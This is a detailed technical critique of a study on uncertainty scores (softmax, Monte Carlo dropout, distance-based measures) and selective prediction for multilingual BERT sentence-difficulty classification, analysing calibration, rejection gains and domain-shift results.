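The sentences come from *ReadMe++* (2023), a collection in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian in which every sentence has its own readability label. Many older collections label only whole documents, so they are poorly suited to judging sentences. A difficult article can contain easy sentences, and a classifier that labels one of them easy would be marked wrong.

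Khallaf and Sharoff merged the graded labels into two classes. This creates some unavoidable ambiguity, because sentences of almost equal difficulty can fall into different classes.

The classifier was multilingual BERT, a transformer network that Google pretrained on text in about a hundred languages. The dropout rate was 0.3, and the Monte Carlo scores used 20 passes. For five-fold cross-validation, the researchers split the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. Accuracy averaged 81.8% over the five languages.

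The study compared ten uncertainty scores. Six use class probabilities. Softmax response and entropy come from a single pass, while sampled maximum probability, entropy of the average, probability variance and BALD come from the 20 dropout passes. With two classes, entropy gives the same ranking as softmax response, and entropy of the average gives the same ranking as sampled maximum probability, so the ten scores produce only eight different rankings.

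### Distance-based and hybrid scores

Three of the other scores measure how unusual a sentence is. They use its internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes just before it assigns class probabilities.

Mahalanobis distance compares this representation, h, with the average representation μ_c of the training sentences in each class c, and keeps the smallest result:

Mahalanobis score = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

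Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training representations spread in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A sentence 2 units from the class average on the first feature scores 2² ÷ 4 = 1. If it is instead 2 units away on the second feature, where the training sentences hardly vary, it scores 2² ÷ 0.25 = 16.

The score does not distinguish an ambiguous sentence from one that is just unusual. With a single feature of variance 1 and class averages at 0 and 4, a sentence at 2 is halfway between the classes and scores 4. A sentence at −2 also scores 4, though there is little doubt that it belongs to the first class, since the second is much farther away.

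The local outlier factor measures how isolated a sentence is compared with its nearest neighbours in the training data. It estimates the density around each point as roughly one divided by the average distance to that point's own neighbours. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by the sentence's density. A score near 1 is ordinary, and a higher score means the sentence is more isolated than its neighbours. For example, if the neighbours have an average density of 6 and the sentence has a density of 2, the score is 3.

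An isolation forest uses many trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the data on a random feature at a random value until the sentence is alone in its branch. Unusual sentences need fewer splits. The simplest form of the score is 2 to the power of minus the average number of splits, so a sentence that averages two splits scores 0.25 and one that averages five scores about 0.03.

The tenth score, called HUQ-MD, is a hybrid of Mahalanobis distance and softmax response. The two have different units, so the method first replaces each value with its rank in a dataset:

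hybrid score = (1 − α) × rank by Mahalanobis distance + α × rank by softmax response

The weight α is between 0 and 1. If a sentence is more unusual than 90% of the others but has a higher softmax response than only 40% of them, an α of 0.5 gives it a score of 0.65.

### Which scores find the errors

Averaging over dropout passes made the ranking of errors slightly worse in most languages. In English, ROC-AUC fell from 0.70 with softmax response to 0.65 with sampled maximum probability. It fell from 0.64 to 0.62 in French, from 0.65 to 0.64 in Russian, and from 0.64 to 0.63 in Arabic. BALD did no better, with 0.62 in Arabic, 0.61 in English and French, and 0.57 in Hindi.

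The results are similar for the normalised area under the risk-coverage curve, which is scaled so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. This scaling removes much of the effect of the classifier's accuracy.

| Language | Softmax response | Sampled maximum probability | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| English | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| French | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
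| Russian | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Hindi | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

Sampled maximum probability is ahead of softmax response only in Hindi, and the differences between the two scores are small compared with the variation between folds. In Russian, softmax response averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.39. Since no fold can score above 1, its ranking was almost certainly worse than random in at least one fold.

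The best evidence for dropout on familiar data comes from the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more of the predictions a score ranks as most uncertain are errors. A random ranking gets an area roughly equal to the error rate. Sampled maximum probability beat softmax response by 0.32 to 0.30 in Arabic and by 0.33 to 0.30 in Hindi, but did worse in English, French and Russian. This fits the idea that dropout helps more in languages with less text, but differences of 0.02 and 0.03 over five folds are weak support for it.

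Isolation forest ranked errors much better than any probability-based score. Its ROC-AUC was 0.73 in Arabic and English, 0.78 in French, 0.74 in Russian and 0.67 in Hindi. In Arabic, its lead over all nine other scores was statistically significant. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.75 in Russian and 0.72 in English, and the hybrid reached 0.76 in French. The local outlier factor also measures how unusual a sentence is, but it was the weakest, at 0.54 to 0.59 in Arabic, English, French and Hindi.

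On ROC-AUC in English, by contrast, only the local outlier factor was significantly worse than the best score. The significance tests compare each score with the best one, so they do not directly compare dropout with softmax. They also rest on five folds, and the training sets of any two folds share three quarters of their sentences, so the folds provide less independent evidence than five separate experiments would.

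The isolation forest score ignores the class probabilities, so it is a little odd that it finds errors better than they do. Khallaf and Sharoff examined the errors that the methods ranked as most uncertain and found sentences with many clauses or dense punctuation, unusual vocabulary, and subjects or genres missing from the training set. The isolation forest may do better because it is good at spotting such sentences.

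Isolation forest may mainly detect complex sentences, and rejecting sentences by such a score can lower macro F1 even when its ROC-AUC is above chance. The study's rejection tests give some reason for concern, since the gains from isolation forest varied widely between languages and domains despite its high ROC-AUC.

### Which scores are calibrated

Variance and BALD look better on calibration. The table shows the Arabic results for all ten scores. A positive value in the third column means average confidence was higher than accuracy. The fourth column gives the slope of a straight line fitted to correctness (1 or 0) against confidence, which is ideally 1.

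| Score | ROC-AUC | Average confidence minus accuracy | Slope | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Entropy, one pass | 0.64 | −0.09 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Sampled maximum probability | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.63 | −0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Probability variance | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| BALD | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
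| Hybrid | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | −0.15 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

In English, variance and BALD had an ECE of about 0.08, compared with 0.15 for softmax response. BALD also had the lowest ECE in French, 0.09 compared with 0.16 for softmax response. Averaging the probabilities over dropout passes did not improve calibration. Sampled maximum probability had an ECE of 0.16 in English and Hindi and 0.17 in French, equal to softmax response or slightly worse. In Arabic, the entropy of the average was worse calibrated than single-pass entropy. The claim of better calibration therefore holds only for variance and BALD, the two scores that measure disagreement between passes.

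It isn't obvious what the result means even for variance and BALD. The highest softmax probability is meant to be the chance of a correct answer, so one can check it against the share of correct answers, but a variance of 0.076 isn't an estimate of that chance. The documentation of PyKEEN, a software library for models that predict missing facts in databases, warns that the absolute variance of dropout predictions is usually hard to interpret, although comparing variances can show which predictions are more uncertain.

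Khallaf and Sharoff rescaled the values of every score and treated them as confidences to compute an ECE, so the result depends on the choice of scale. For example, subtracting a variance of 0.076 from 1 gives a confidence of 0.924, while subtracting its square root, the standard deviation of 0.276, gives 0.724. Variance and standard deviation rank every sentence in the same order and are both reasonable measures of how much the passes disagree, but they would have quite different calibration errors.

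In the study, softmax response and single-pass entropy differ only in scale, yet the ECE of softmax response was 0.15 or 0.16 in all five languages, while that of entropy ranged from 0.20 to 0.25. The difference within a language was between 0.05 and 0.09. BALD's advantage over softmax response was no larger, at 0.02 in Arabic and 0.07 in English and French, so a different but equally defensible scale might have removed it.

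The hybrid looks like the worst-calibrated score, with an ECE of 0.34 in Arabic and 0.39 in English. Khallaf and Sharoff count this as a weakness, but the high ECE is almost no evidence of whether the hybrid can identify errors. The hybrid is a weighted average of ranks. If the ranks run evenly from 0 to 1, its average confidence is one half however accurate the classifier is. That is 32 points too low for a classifier that is right 82% of the time, and ECE can never be smaller than this gap.

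A system that assigned complete certainty to every sentence would have an ECE equal to its error rate, which was 0.18 on average. Single-pass entropy did worse, with an average ECE of 0.23 over the five languages. The local outlier factor had the lowest ECE in Arabic (0.11) and Hindi (0.12), but its ROC-AUC there was only 0.58 and 0.54, so choosing a score for abstention by its ECE would have meant using one close to the worst available.

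BALD's calibration varied less between folds. In English, the standard deviation of its ECE was 0.017, compared with 0.096 for both softmax response and sampled maximum probability. This is the strongest support for calling its calibration "robust", though a score that gives nearly every sentence the same high confidence would also vary little.

A fairer comparison would first convert every score into an estimated probability that the prediction is correct, by fitting an increasing function to a separate set of labelled sentences. Softmax response and entropy would then have nearly the same ECE, as they should. The remaining differences on new data would show which scores stay calibrated when the data change.

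### Two readings of the calibration slope

In the appendix, Khallaf and Sharoff interpret a slope below 1 as overconfidence and a slope above 1 as underconfidence, but in the main text they do the reverse.

The appendix is closer to the usual reading. Suppose accuracy is 0.70 on sentences with a confidence of 0.60 and 0.86 on those with a confidence of 1. Accuracy rises by 0.16 as confidence rises by 0.40, so the slope is 0.4. The most confident predictions are too confident, as the appendix implies, but the least confident ones are not confident enough. A low slope therefore means that confidences are too spread out, but not necessarily too high on average. For example, softmax response in Arabic had a slope of 0.37, although its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy.

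The confusion does not affect which scores did best, because the ideal slope is 1 on either reading and every slope in the Arabic table is below 1. But the slope, like ECE, depends on the scale of the confidences. Stretching them over twice the range halves the slope, so the high slopes of variance and BALD call for the same caution as their low ECE.

### Stable thresholds

In the rejection experiments, Khallaf and Sharoff withheld the most uncertain 1%, 5%, 10% or 15% of the test sentences. These percentages are rejection rates, though they call them thresholds. The uncertainty cut-off for each rate comes from sorting the test set itself, so it can differ between languages and folds.

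The experiments can show that rejecting 10% of the sentences helps in several settings. Because they did not apply a cut-off from one dataset to another, they cannot show that a fixed BALD value or softmax probability would reject a similar share of sentences or leave a similar error rate in each setting.

The calibration slopes are only indirect evidence, but they make it unwise to assume that a confidence cut-off would transfer from one language to another. For BALD, which uses dropout, the slope was 0.77 in Arabic, 0.72 in English, 0.58 in French and 0.38 in Russian. Taken literally, a drop of 0.1 in rescaled confidence corresponded to a fall in accuracy of about 8 percentage points in Arabic but only 4 in Russian. Softmax response was also inconsistent, with slopes from 0.19 in Hindi to 0.44 in English. The slopes vary a good deal between folds and describe the whole range of confidence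 rather than one cut-off, so they cannot replace a direct test.

### Risk-coverage areas that are too large

The reported areas under the risk-coverage curve range from 0.72 to 0.95. These values cannot be correct average error rates for a classifier that is wrong 18% of the time.

With an error rate E, a random ranking has an expected area of E, or about 0.18. The largest possible area belongs to a score that ranks every error as more certain than every correct answer. Selective risk is then 1 until coverage reaches E, and falls as E ÷ coverage after that, so the area is:

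E + E × log(1 ÷ E) = 0.182 + 0.182 × 1.70 = 0.49

Even the worst possible score could not reach the values in the paper. The formula in the appendix does not explain them either, because it adds up the selective risks without dividing by the number of sentences, which would normally give results far above 1 on a large test set.

The numbers make sense if most of them are areas under a curve of accuracy against coverage. A random ranking would then score about 0.82 and a perfect one about 0.98. Softmax response has a reported area of 0.88 in Arabic. That puts it 37% of the way from random to perfect, close to its reported normalised area of 0.35. The correlations between measures also fit this reading, because larger reported areas tend to accompany higher ROC-AUC values in all five languages, whereas areas under a risk curve should shrink as the ranking improves.

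Isolation forest still doesn't fit. In English it has the same ROC-AUC as the hybrid, 0.73, and a similar normalised area, 0.51 against 0.47, but its raw area is 0.81 and the hybrid's is 0.94. Within a fold, the normalised area is a linear rescaling of the raw one, so two scores that are close on one should be close on the other. The raw-area calculation probably ranked isolation forest's sentences in reverse. The isolation forest formula in the appendix has a minus sign that makes ordinary sentences score higher than unusual ones, and Khallaf and Sharoff describe inverting the output to correct this. Omitting the inversion from only the raw-area calculation would produce this pattern.

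Because of this mistake, the tables mark isolation forest as the best method on this measure. They count a low area as good, but on an accuracy curve its 0.81 would be the worst result in English. The study also flips measures on which lower is better, then averages the standardised results over languages. If it flipped this one, the average rewarded poor rankings. ROC-AUC and the normalised area are more reliable, and both still favour isolation forest.

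### How far the quality measures agree

Khallaf and Sharoff judged the scores by nine quality measures and used Kendall's τ to calculate how much the measures agree with each other. It is the share of pairs of results that two measures put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the measures agree on 75% of pairs, and a τ of 0 means that they agree on half, as they would by chance.

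Among pairs of measures of different kinds, ROC-AUC and the normalised risk-coverage area agreed best, with τ between 0.57 in Russian and 0.80 in Hindi. For ROC-AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which both measure error detection, τ ranged from 0.52 to 0.65. Agreement between ROC-AUC and ECE was close to chance in every language, with τ between −0.17 and 0. Galil and colleagues found a clearer link among image classifiers, where better ranking tended to accompany lower ECE. But they compared different networks using one score, whereas most of the variation here comes from putting different scores on a common scale.

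ECE rose as average confidence fell relative to accuracy (τ between −0.27 and −0.61). The largest calibration errors in this study came from confidences that were too low, such as the hybrid's ranks and the rescaled entropies, although neural networks are better known for being too confident. These low confidences are another sign that the choice of scale influenced the results.

For abstention, the most relevant comparison is between ROC-AUC and the F1 score on the predictions that remain. When the system kept the most confident 95% of predictions, τ between the two was 0.34 in Arabic, 0.28 in Hindi, 0.18 in French, 0.07 in Russian and 0.01 in English. ROC-AUC was thus a weak predictor of F1 at a low rejection rate, partly because F1 also depends on the classifier's accuracy in each fold, which no uncertainty score controls, and partly because ROC-AUC averages over all cut-offs.

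Khallaf and Sharoff's discussion of the detailed results differs from their abstract. In the discussion, they call Mahalanobis distance "the most reliable and consistent choice" across languages and measures, and describe softmax response and entropy as effective and robust. Their case for dropout depends mainly on their results from rejecting sentences from new domains and languages.

### Computing time

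The researchers timed each method on one NVIDIA L40S GPU. The local outlier factor and isolation forest were the fastest, at just over 1.3 seconds per fold. Softmax response and entropy took about 1.6 seconds, Mahalanobis distance and the hybrid took 5.8 seconds, and the Monte Carlo dropout scores took 21.1 seconds.

Twenty dropout passes took 13 times as long as one ordinary pass, rather than 20 times, probably because some of the work, such as preparing the text, happens only once. If every pass takes the same time, each takes about 1.03 seconds and the fixed work takes about 0.57 seconds. Halving the number of passes would therefore nearly halve the running time but make the averages noisier. All four dropout scores use the same 20 passes, so computing the other three after the first takes almost no extra time.

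Softmax response requires almost no extra computation, because the system already needs the class probabilities to make its prediction. The distance-based scores also take little computation, but they require the training data, or at least statistics computed from them, which an organisation may not have if it uses a classifier that someone else trained.

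## Sentence difficulty in new domains and languages: how abstaining changes macro F1

In the abstract of *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff report that withholding the most uncertain 10% of sentences raises macro F1 from 0.81 to 0.85. Their conclusions attribute this gain to softmax response, but readers of the abstract could easily credit Monte Carlo dropout, which is praised just before the figures. The sentences came from the same collection as the training data.

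### Gains on familiar sentences

The table shows how many points macro F1 rose on familiar data, averaged over five folds. One point is 0.01 of macro F1.

| Language | Softmax response, 5% rejected | Sampled maximum probability, 5% | Softmax response, 10% | Sampled maximum probability, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.51 | 1.74 | 3.37 | 2.74 |
| English | 1.86 | 1.82 | 3.18 | 2.87 |
| French | 2.07 | 1.70 | 3.00 | 3.03 |
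| Russian | 1.73 | 1.81 | 3.82 | 4.17 |
| Hindi | 0.85 | 1.12 | 1.91 | 2.57 |
| Average | 1.60 | 1.64 | 3.06 | 3.08 |

The two scores are practically tied. Their averages at 10% differ by 0.02 points, while in Russian both have a standard deviation between folds above 2 points. So on familiar data, the 20 dropout passes added almost nothing over a single pass.

Rejecting 15% of sentences by softmax response raised macro F1 by 4.3 points in English, 4.7 in French, 4.6 in Russian and 2.5 in Hindi. Averaged over these four languages, the first 5% of rejected sentences added 1.6 points, the next 5% about 1.4 and the last 5% about 1.0. Chow's analysis predicts these diminishing gains. At a rejection rate of 1%, even the best uncertainty scores raised macro F1 by only about 0.6 points.

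Khallaf and Sharoff's appendix gives an average gain of 3.4 points at 10%, which is higher than either average in the table. It matches the average of the best result in each language: softmax response in Arabic (3.37), probability variance in English (3.54), Mahalanobis distance in French (3.42) and Russian (4.18), and sampled maximum probability in Hindi (2.57). Nobody could have known in advance which score would do best in each language, so 3.1 points is a fairer estimate of the gain from using a single score.

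The starting value is also uncertain, because the study reports an overall macro F1 of 0.83 as well as the 0.81 in the abstract. The 0.83 is higher than the average accuracy of 81.8%, but with two classes macro F1 cannot exceed accuracy on the same predictions. The F1 score for each class is 2T ÷ (2T + W), where T is the number of correct predictions of that class and W is the total number of errors, which is the same for both classes. Putting the average of the two T values into this formula gives the accuracy. Because the formula rises more slowly as T grows, the average of the two F1 scores can only be equal to or lower than the accuracy.

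An average over the five languages therefore can't be above 0.818. The 0.81 is consistent with that limit, but the 0.83 must come from a different weighting of the languages or from other runs. Adding 3.1 points to 0.81 gives 0.84, and the sum rounds to the published 0.85 only if the unrounded starting value is just under 0.815. "About three points" therefore describes the result better than "0.81 to 0.85".

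### What the 58% figure measures

Khallaf and Sharoff write that rejecting 1% of predictions with the best methods "captures 58.0% of errors on average". This is impossible for a classifier with 81.8% accuracy, which gets 182 out of 1,000 sentences wrong. Rejecting 1% removes ten sentences, and therefore at most ten of the 182 errors, or 5.5%. Capturing 58% of the errors would require rejecting at least 106 sentences.

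The column behind the claim gives the share of rejected sentences that were wrong. If 58% of the ten rejected sentences are wrong, rejection catches about six errors, roughly 3% of the total. Khallaf and Sharoff's comparison with a random score in the same passage supports this reading. They say that a random score would detect 19.2% (it should be 18.2%, given the accuracy), which is the share of randomly rejected sentences that would be wrong. A random score that rejects 1% of the sentences would catch 1% of the errors.

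The 58% is also based on very few sentences. The Arabic percentages are all consistent with three rejected sentences per fold, so the reported peak of 66.7% amounts to ten misclassified sentences out of fifteen rejected, compared with five out of fifteen for softmax response.

The figures for rejecting 10% of sentences are steadier. Averaged over the languages, about 41% of the predictions rejected using softmax response were wrong. For 1,000 sentences, that means withholding 100 answers, about 41 of them wrong and 59 correct. This removes between a fifth and a quarter of all errors, and accuracy rises from 0.818 on all sentences to about 0.843 on the 900 that remain.

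### Encyclopedias and news

The harder tests applied the classifiers trained on the original collection to text from other sources. Four test sets, in Catalan, English, French and Spanish, combine sentences from Wikipedia with simpler ones from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children. The fifth, Simplext, has 334 sentences of Spanish news. The training languages included English and French but not Catalan or Spanish, so the Catalan and Spanish sets tested a new language as well as a new kind of text.

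Macro F1 before any rejection fell to about 0.68. Some of the apparent errors are probably labeling mistakes, because encyclopedia sentences inherit the difficulty label of their whole document (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026, *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?*).

This table gives the change in macro F1 in points, with the standard deviation over the five classifiers.

| Test set | Softmax response, 5% rejected | Sampled maximum probability, 5% | Softmax response, 15% | Sampled maximum probability, 15% |
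|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan encyclopedias | −0.90 ± 0.75 | 0.61 ± 1.01 | −0.13 ± 1.98 | 2.61 ± 0.75 |
| English encyclopedias | 0.23 ± 0.64 | 1.44 ± 0.36 | 2.56 ± 0.97 | 4.64 ± 0.94 |
| French encyclopedias | 0.25 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.15 | 2.15 ± 0.26 | 2.85 ± 0.29 |
| Spanish encyclopedias | 0.89 ± 0.27 | 0.99 ± 0.40 | 2.64 ± 0.65 | 2.98 ± 0.56 |
| Spanish news (Simplext) | −1.79 ± 1.38 | 0.72 ± 2.47 | −0.16 ± 6.21 | 2.78 ± 6.04 |

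Dropout now does meaningfully better than softmax response. Averaged over the five sets, softmax response lowered macro F1 by 0.3 points at a rejection rate of 5%, while sampled maximum probability, the dropout score, raised it by 0.9. At 15%, softmax response raised it by 1.4 points and sampled maximum probability by 3.2. Dropout's lead is best supported in English, where a lead of 2.1 points at 15% is about twice the spread of either score, and in French, where the lead is only 0.7 points but the spread is under 0.3. In the Spanish encyclopedias, the lead is smaller than the spread.

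The advantage comes from averaging the passes. Scores that measure disagreement between passes did less well, although in theory disagreement should be most informative on unfamiliar inputs. At 15%, probability variance gained 3.2 points in English and BALD 2.9, compared with 4.6 for sampled maximum probability. In French they were no better than softmax response, and in Catalan they gained 0.5 and 0.1 points, with spreads of 2.5 and 3.1. They were ahead only in the Spanish encyclopedias, by about 0.2 points. Variance and BALD probably did less well elsewhere because they miss ambiguous sentences on which the passes agree.

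Even with the best of these gains, the classifier performs far worse than on familiar text. If English starts at a macro F1 of about 0.68, rejecting 15% of the sentences by sampled maximum probability raises it to roughly 0.73, still well below the 0.81 on familiar data without rejection. If the error rate is 32% and 53% of rejected sentences are misclassified, as in English, reducing the error rate to the 18% seen on familiar data would require rejecting about 39% of the sentences. In practice it would require rejecting more, because the share of errors among rejected sentences falls as the rejection rate rises.

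### The same errors, a smaller gain

At a rejection rate of 15%, softmax response picked out wrong predictions about equally well in three of the shifted sets. Errors made up 43.6% of the rejected sentences in English, 44.2% in Catalan and 43.9% in the Spanish news. Yet macro F1 rose by 2.6 points in English and fell slightly in the other two.

The rejection formula explains most of this, because the gain depends on how far the error rate among rejected sentences exceeds the overall error rate. If 44% of the rejected 15% are errors, accuracy improves by 4.6 points when the overall error rate is 18%, by 2.1 points when it is 32%, and not at all when it is 44%.

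English shows the same effect between familiar and shifted text. When softmax response rejected 10% of the familiar sentences, 37.4% of the rejected sentences were errors and macro F1 rose by 3.2 points. On the encyclopedias, 40.6% of the rejected sentences were errors, but macro F1 rose by only 1.1 points. Sampled maximum probability raised macro F1 by 2.9 points in both settings, but this required the share of errors among its rejected sentences to rise from 34.0% on the familiar text to 53.6% on the encyclopedias.

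The two scores also give a rough estimate of the break-even share, the percentage of rejected sentences that must be wrong for macro F1 to stay level. A straight line through their results at 15% reaches zero gain at about 32% in English, 38% in French, 45% in Catalan and 44% in the Spanish news. The method is crude, but it is reassuring that the results at 5% give nearly the same estimates (33%, 38%, 44% and 42%).

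The English value fits a baseline of 0.68, but the values for Catalan and the Spanish news are too high. Either the classifiers were much worse on these two sets than 0.68 suggests, or abstaining disproportionately discarded correct answers from the class that had fewer of them, which lowers macro F1 even when accuracy improves. Distinguishing these explanations would require the number of rejected sentences in each class.

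Softmax response did worse than random rejection on the Spanish news at 5%. Only 15.3% of the sentences it rejected had been misclassified, so a system using this score would have sent mostly correct predictions to a human and kept errors in its output.

### What the spreads include

At a 5% rejection rate, the percentages for the Spanish news are consistent with each classifier rejecting 17 sentences, about one twentieth of the 334 in the set. So each of the five classifiers must have labelled the whole set. Across the five, 13 of 85 rejections were errors with softmax response, and 45 of 85 were errors with sampled maximum probability. The Catalan percentages imply a similarly small set of about 345 sentences.

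The standard deviations therefore measure how much results vary between classifiers trained on overlapping parts of one collection. They don't include the variation from testing on another 334 news sentences, which could be large with so few sentences. On the news set, the variation between classifiers alone is about 6 points at 15%, twice the lead of sampled maximum probability, so the average there is only a weak reason to prefer dropout.

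The spreads may overstate the uncertainty in the comparison between the two scores. Both scores use the same five classifiers, so a classifier that does unusually badly on the news may lower both gains. The difference between the gains could then vary less than either gain. Checking this would require the standard deviation of that difference, but the study's tables contain only the spread for each score separately.

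Sampled maximum probability was ahead in all five shifted sets at both 5% and 15%. If the scores were equally good and the sets independent, dropout would win all five by chance about once in 32 trials. But the sets are not independent, since four have the same two kinds of source and all five test the same classifiers. The pattern is therefore real evidence for dropout with these classifiers, but much weaker evidence about others.

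All of the classifiers were versions of multilingual BERT with the same dropout rate, so another model or rate might give different results. The task also has only two classes, so sampled maximum probability and the entropy of the average prediction rank sentences identically. Khallaf and Sharoff name both as strong methods under shift, which counts one result twice. With more classes the two rankings could differ, but the researchers leave that case to future work.

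### Distance-based scores

Mahalanobis distance was among the best scores on familiar data. At a rejection rate of 15%, it gained 4.6 macro F1 points in Arabic and 5.3 in Russian, the highest results in both languages. On the out-of-domain encyclopedias, it gained only 1.0 points in Catalan, 1.1 in English and 1.3 in French, and on the Spanish news it lost 3.1 points, with a spread of 8.0. The hybrid of Mahalanobis distance and softmax response lost 2.3 points on the news, so adding the softmax score helped little.

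The other two distance-based scores were even less predictable. In the Spanish encyclopedias at 5%, the local outlier factor raised macro F1 by 1.7 points, the largest gain of all ten scores, and 62.5% of the sentences it rejected were wrong. In English at 15%, only 27.6% of its rejected sentences were wrong, and macro F1 fell by 0.5 points. With isolation forest, macro F1 also fell by 0.5 points in English, and the average change in Catalan was −0.2 points with a spread of 4.0.

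On familiar French sentences, isolation forest had a much higher ROC-AUC than softmax response, but rejecting 5% of the sentences raised macro F1 less with isolation forest (1.7 points) than with softmax response (2.1 points).

Distance from the training data is a reasonable warning sign of error when most inputs are close to that data. After a change of domain, nearly every sentence is somewhat unusual, and the most unusual ones aren't necessarily the ones the classifier gets wrong. A long encyclopedia sentence full of technical terms may be far from anything in the training set but still obviously complex, so rejecting it would discard a correct answer. This could explain why the local outlier factor did worse than random rejection in English, but not why it succeeded in Spanish.

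Developers can check whether distance-based scores help in a new domain only if they have labelled examples from it. Otherwise, they can only go by performance on familiar data, which was misleading for Mahalanobis distance.

### The sentences that the scores reject

The features that Khallaf and Sharoff found in the most uncertain errors could plausibly cause a sentence difficulty classifier to fail. Punctuation and multiple clauses usually indicate a complex sentence, but a simple story can have both. A medical term can make an otherwise plain sentence look hard, and the training data did not cover health, politics or technology.

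However, the analysis looked only at rejected sentences that were misclassified, and on familiar data about 59% of the sentences that softmax response rejected were classified correctly. If these have just as many clauses and technical terms as the misclassified ones, the scores are detecting unusual writing, and errors are common among the rejected sentences partly because unusual writing is harder to classify. If the correctly classified sentences look ordinary, the scores are detecting something closer to the actual cause of the errors. Comparing the two groups would be an easy next step and would also help explain why the distance-based scores are so erratic.

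### Hindi and Catalan as low-resource languages

The researchers conclude that dropout is particularly useful in lower-resource languages, citing Hindi on familiar data and Catalan on shifted data, though the two languages lack different kinds of resources.

Multilingual BERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, which has far less text in Hindi than in English. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) lists 15.5 gigabytes for English and between 0.09 and 0.18 for Hindi, roughly a hundredth as much. In the experiments of *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (2020), the model was much worse at recognising names in text in languages with little pretraining text and few labelled examples.

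Catalan has between 0.7 and 1.4 gigabytes of pretraining text, the same range as Arabic. It is low-resource compared with English, but it has several times as much text as Hindi. The classifiers saw no labelled Catalan sentences in training. The Catalan test combines a new language, a new kind of text and moderately limited pretraining, so it can't show which of them made softmax response fail.

The other languages suggest that scarcity of text is not the main cause. At a rejection rate of 15% on the encyclopedias, sampled maximum probability outperformed softmax response by 2.7 points in Catalan and 2.1 points in English, even though English had the most pretraining text and the classifiers had trained on it. The lead was only 0.3 points in Spanish, which, like Catalan, the classifiers had not trained on. If dropout mainly compensated for scarce data, English should have had one of the smallest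 leads. A change in the kind of text would better explain the English result, but it would not explain the small lead in Spanish.

Hindi is the cleaner test, because the sentences came from the same collection as the training data. Sampled maximum probability led softmax response by 0.3 points at 5% rejection, 0.7 at 10% and 1.0 at 15%. The rejected sets are nested, so these three results provide little more evidence than one would. The spread between folds at 15% was 1.0 points for softmax response and 1.3 for sampled maximum probability. In Russian, sampled maximum probability led by 0.5 points at 15%, while in Arabic, which has much less text than English, softmax response led by 0.6 points at 10%. The Hindi results give some reason to try dropout in a language with little text, but a developer would still need labelled sentences in that language to find out whether the gain justified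 20 passes.

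## English text classification on familiar data

Khallaf and Sharoff found that, on familiar sentences in five languages, selective prediction raised macro F1 by almost exactly as much with one ordinary pass as with 20 dropout passes. Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) had found a similar result for English in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* and concluded that softmax is often good enough. Several other studies of English text found that Monte Carlo dropout ranks errors clearly better than softmax. The studies disagree partly because they keep dropout on in different layers of the network.

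### Five datasets with dropout in the last layer

Holm and colleagues tested two networks on each of five datasets. The tasks were to sort 20,000 news articles into 20 topics (20 Newsgroups), predict the star rating of Amazon reviews, judge whether IMDb reviews and short SST-2 sentences are positive or negative, and predict whether a Wikipedia text needs a citation. One network was convolutional and took GloVe vectors as input, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. The other took the output of BERT, which represents each word by numbers that depend on the words around it.

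To save time, they ran most of the network once, stored the result, and repeated only the final layer 50 times, dropping half of its inputs each time. They then scored uncertainty either from the average of the 50 predictions or from the votes. If v(k) is the share of passes that predict class k, then:

vote entropy = −Σ_k v(k) log v(k)

A 45-to-5 split gives an entropy of 0.325 nats, and a unanimous vote gives 0. A pass that assigns a class a probability of 0.51 counts as much as one that assigns it 0.99.

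The table shows the results for the BERT network. The values are accuracy for Amazon and macro F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset (classes) | None rejected | Softmax, 10% rejected | Averaged passes, 10% | Vote entropy, 10% | Softmax, 40% | Averaged passes, 40% | Vote entropy, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 0.858 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.905 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.970 |
| Amazon (5) | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.885 | 0.861 | 0.868 |
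| IMDb (2) | 0.936 | 0.969 | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| Wikipedia (2) | 0.923 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.976 |
| SST-2 (2) | 0.744 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.774 | 0.845 | 0.843 | 0.847 |

At a rejection rate of 10%, the three scores perform almost equally well except on 20 Newsgroups, where averaged dropout passes are 0.9 points below softmax. Holm and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. With about 4,000 test articles in 20 Newsgroups, sampling error alone is around half a point, so the 0.2-point difference between softmax and vote entropy means little.

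On the easier tasks, rejecting more texts by vote entropy soon stops improving macro F1. On IMDb, macro F1 was 0.979 after rejecting 20% of the reviews and 0.980 after rejecting 40%, while with softmax it rose from 0.985 to 0.994. This is probably because all the reviews on which the passes agree have a vote entropy of 0, so once the system has rejected the others, any further rejection is arbitrary.

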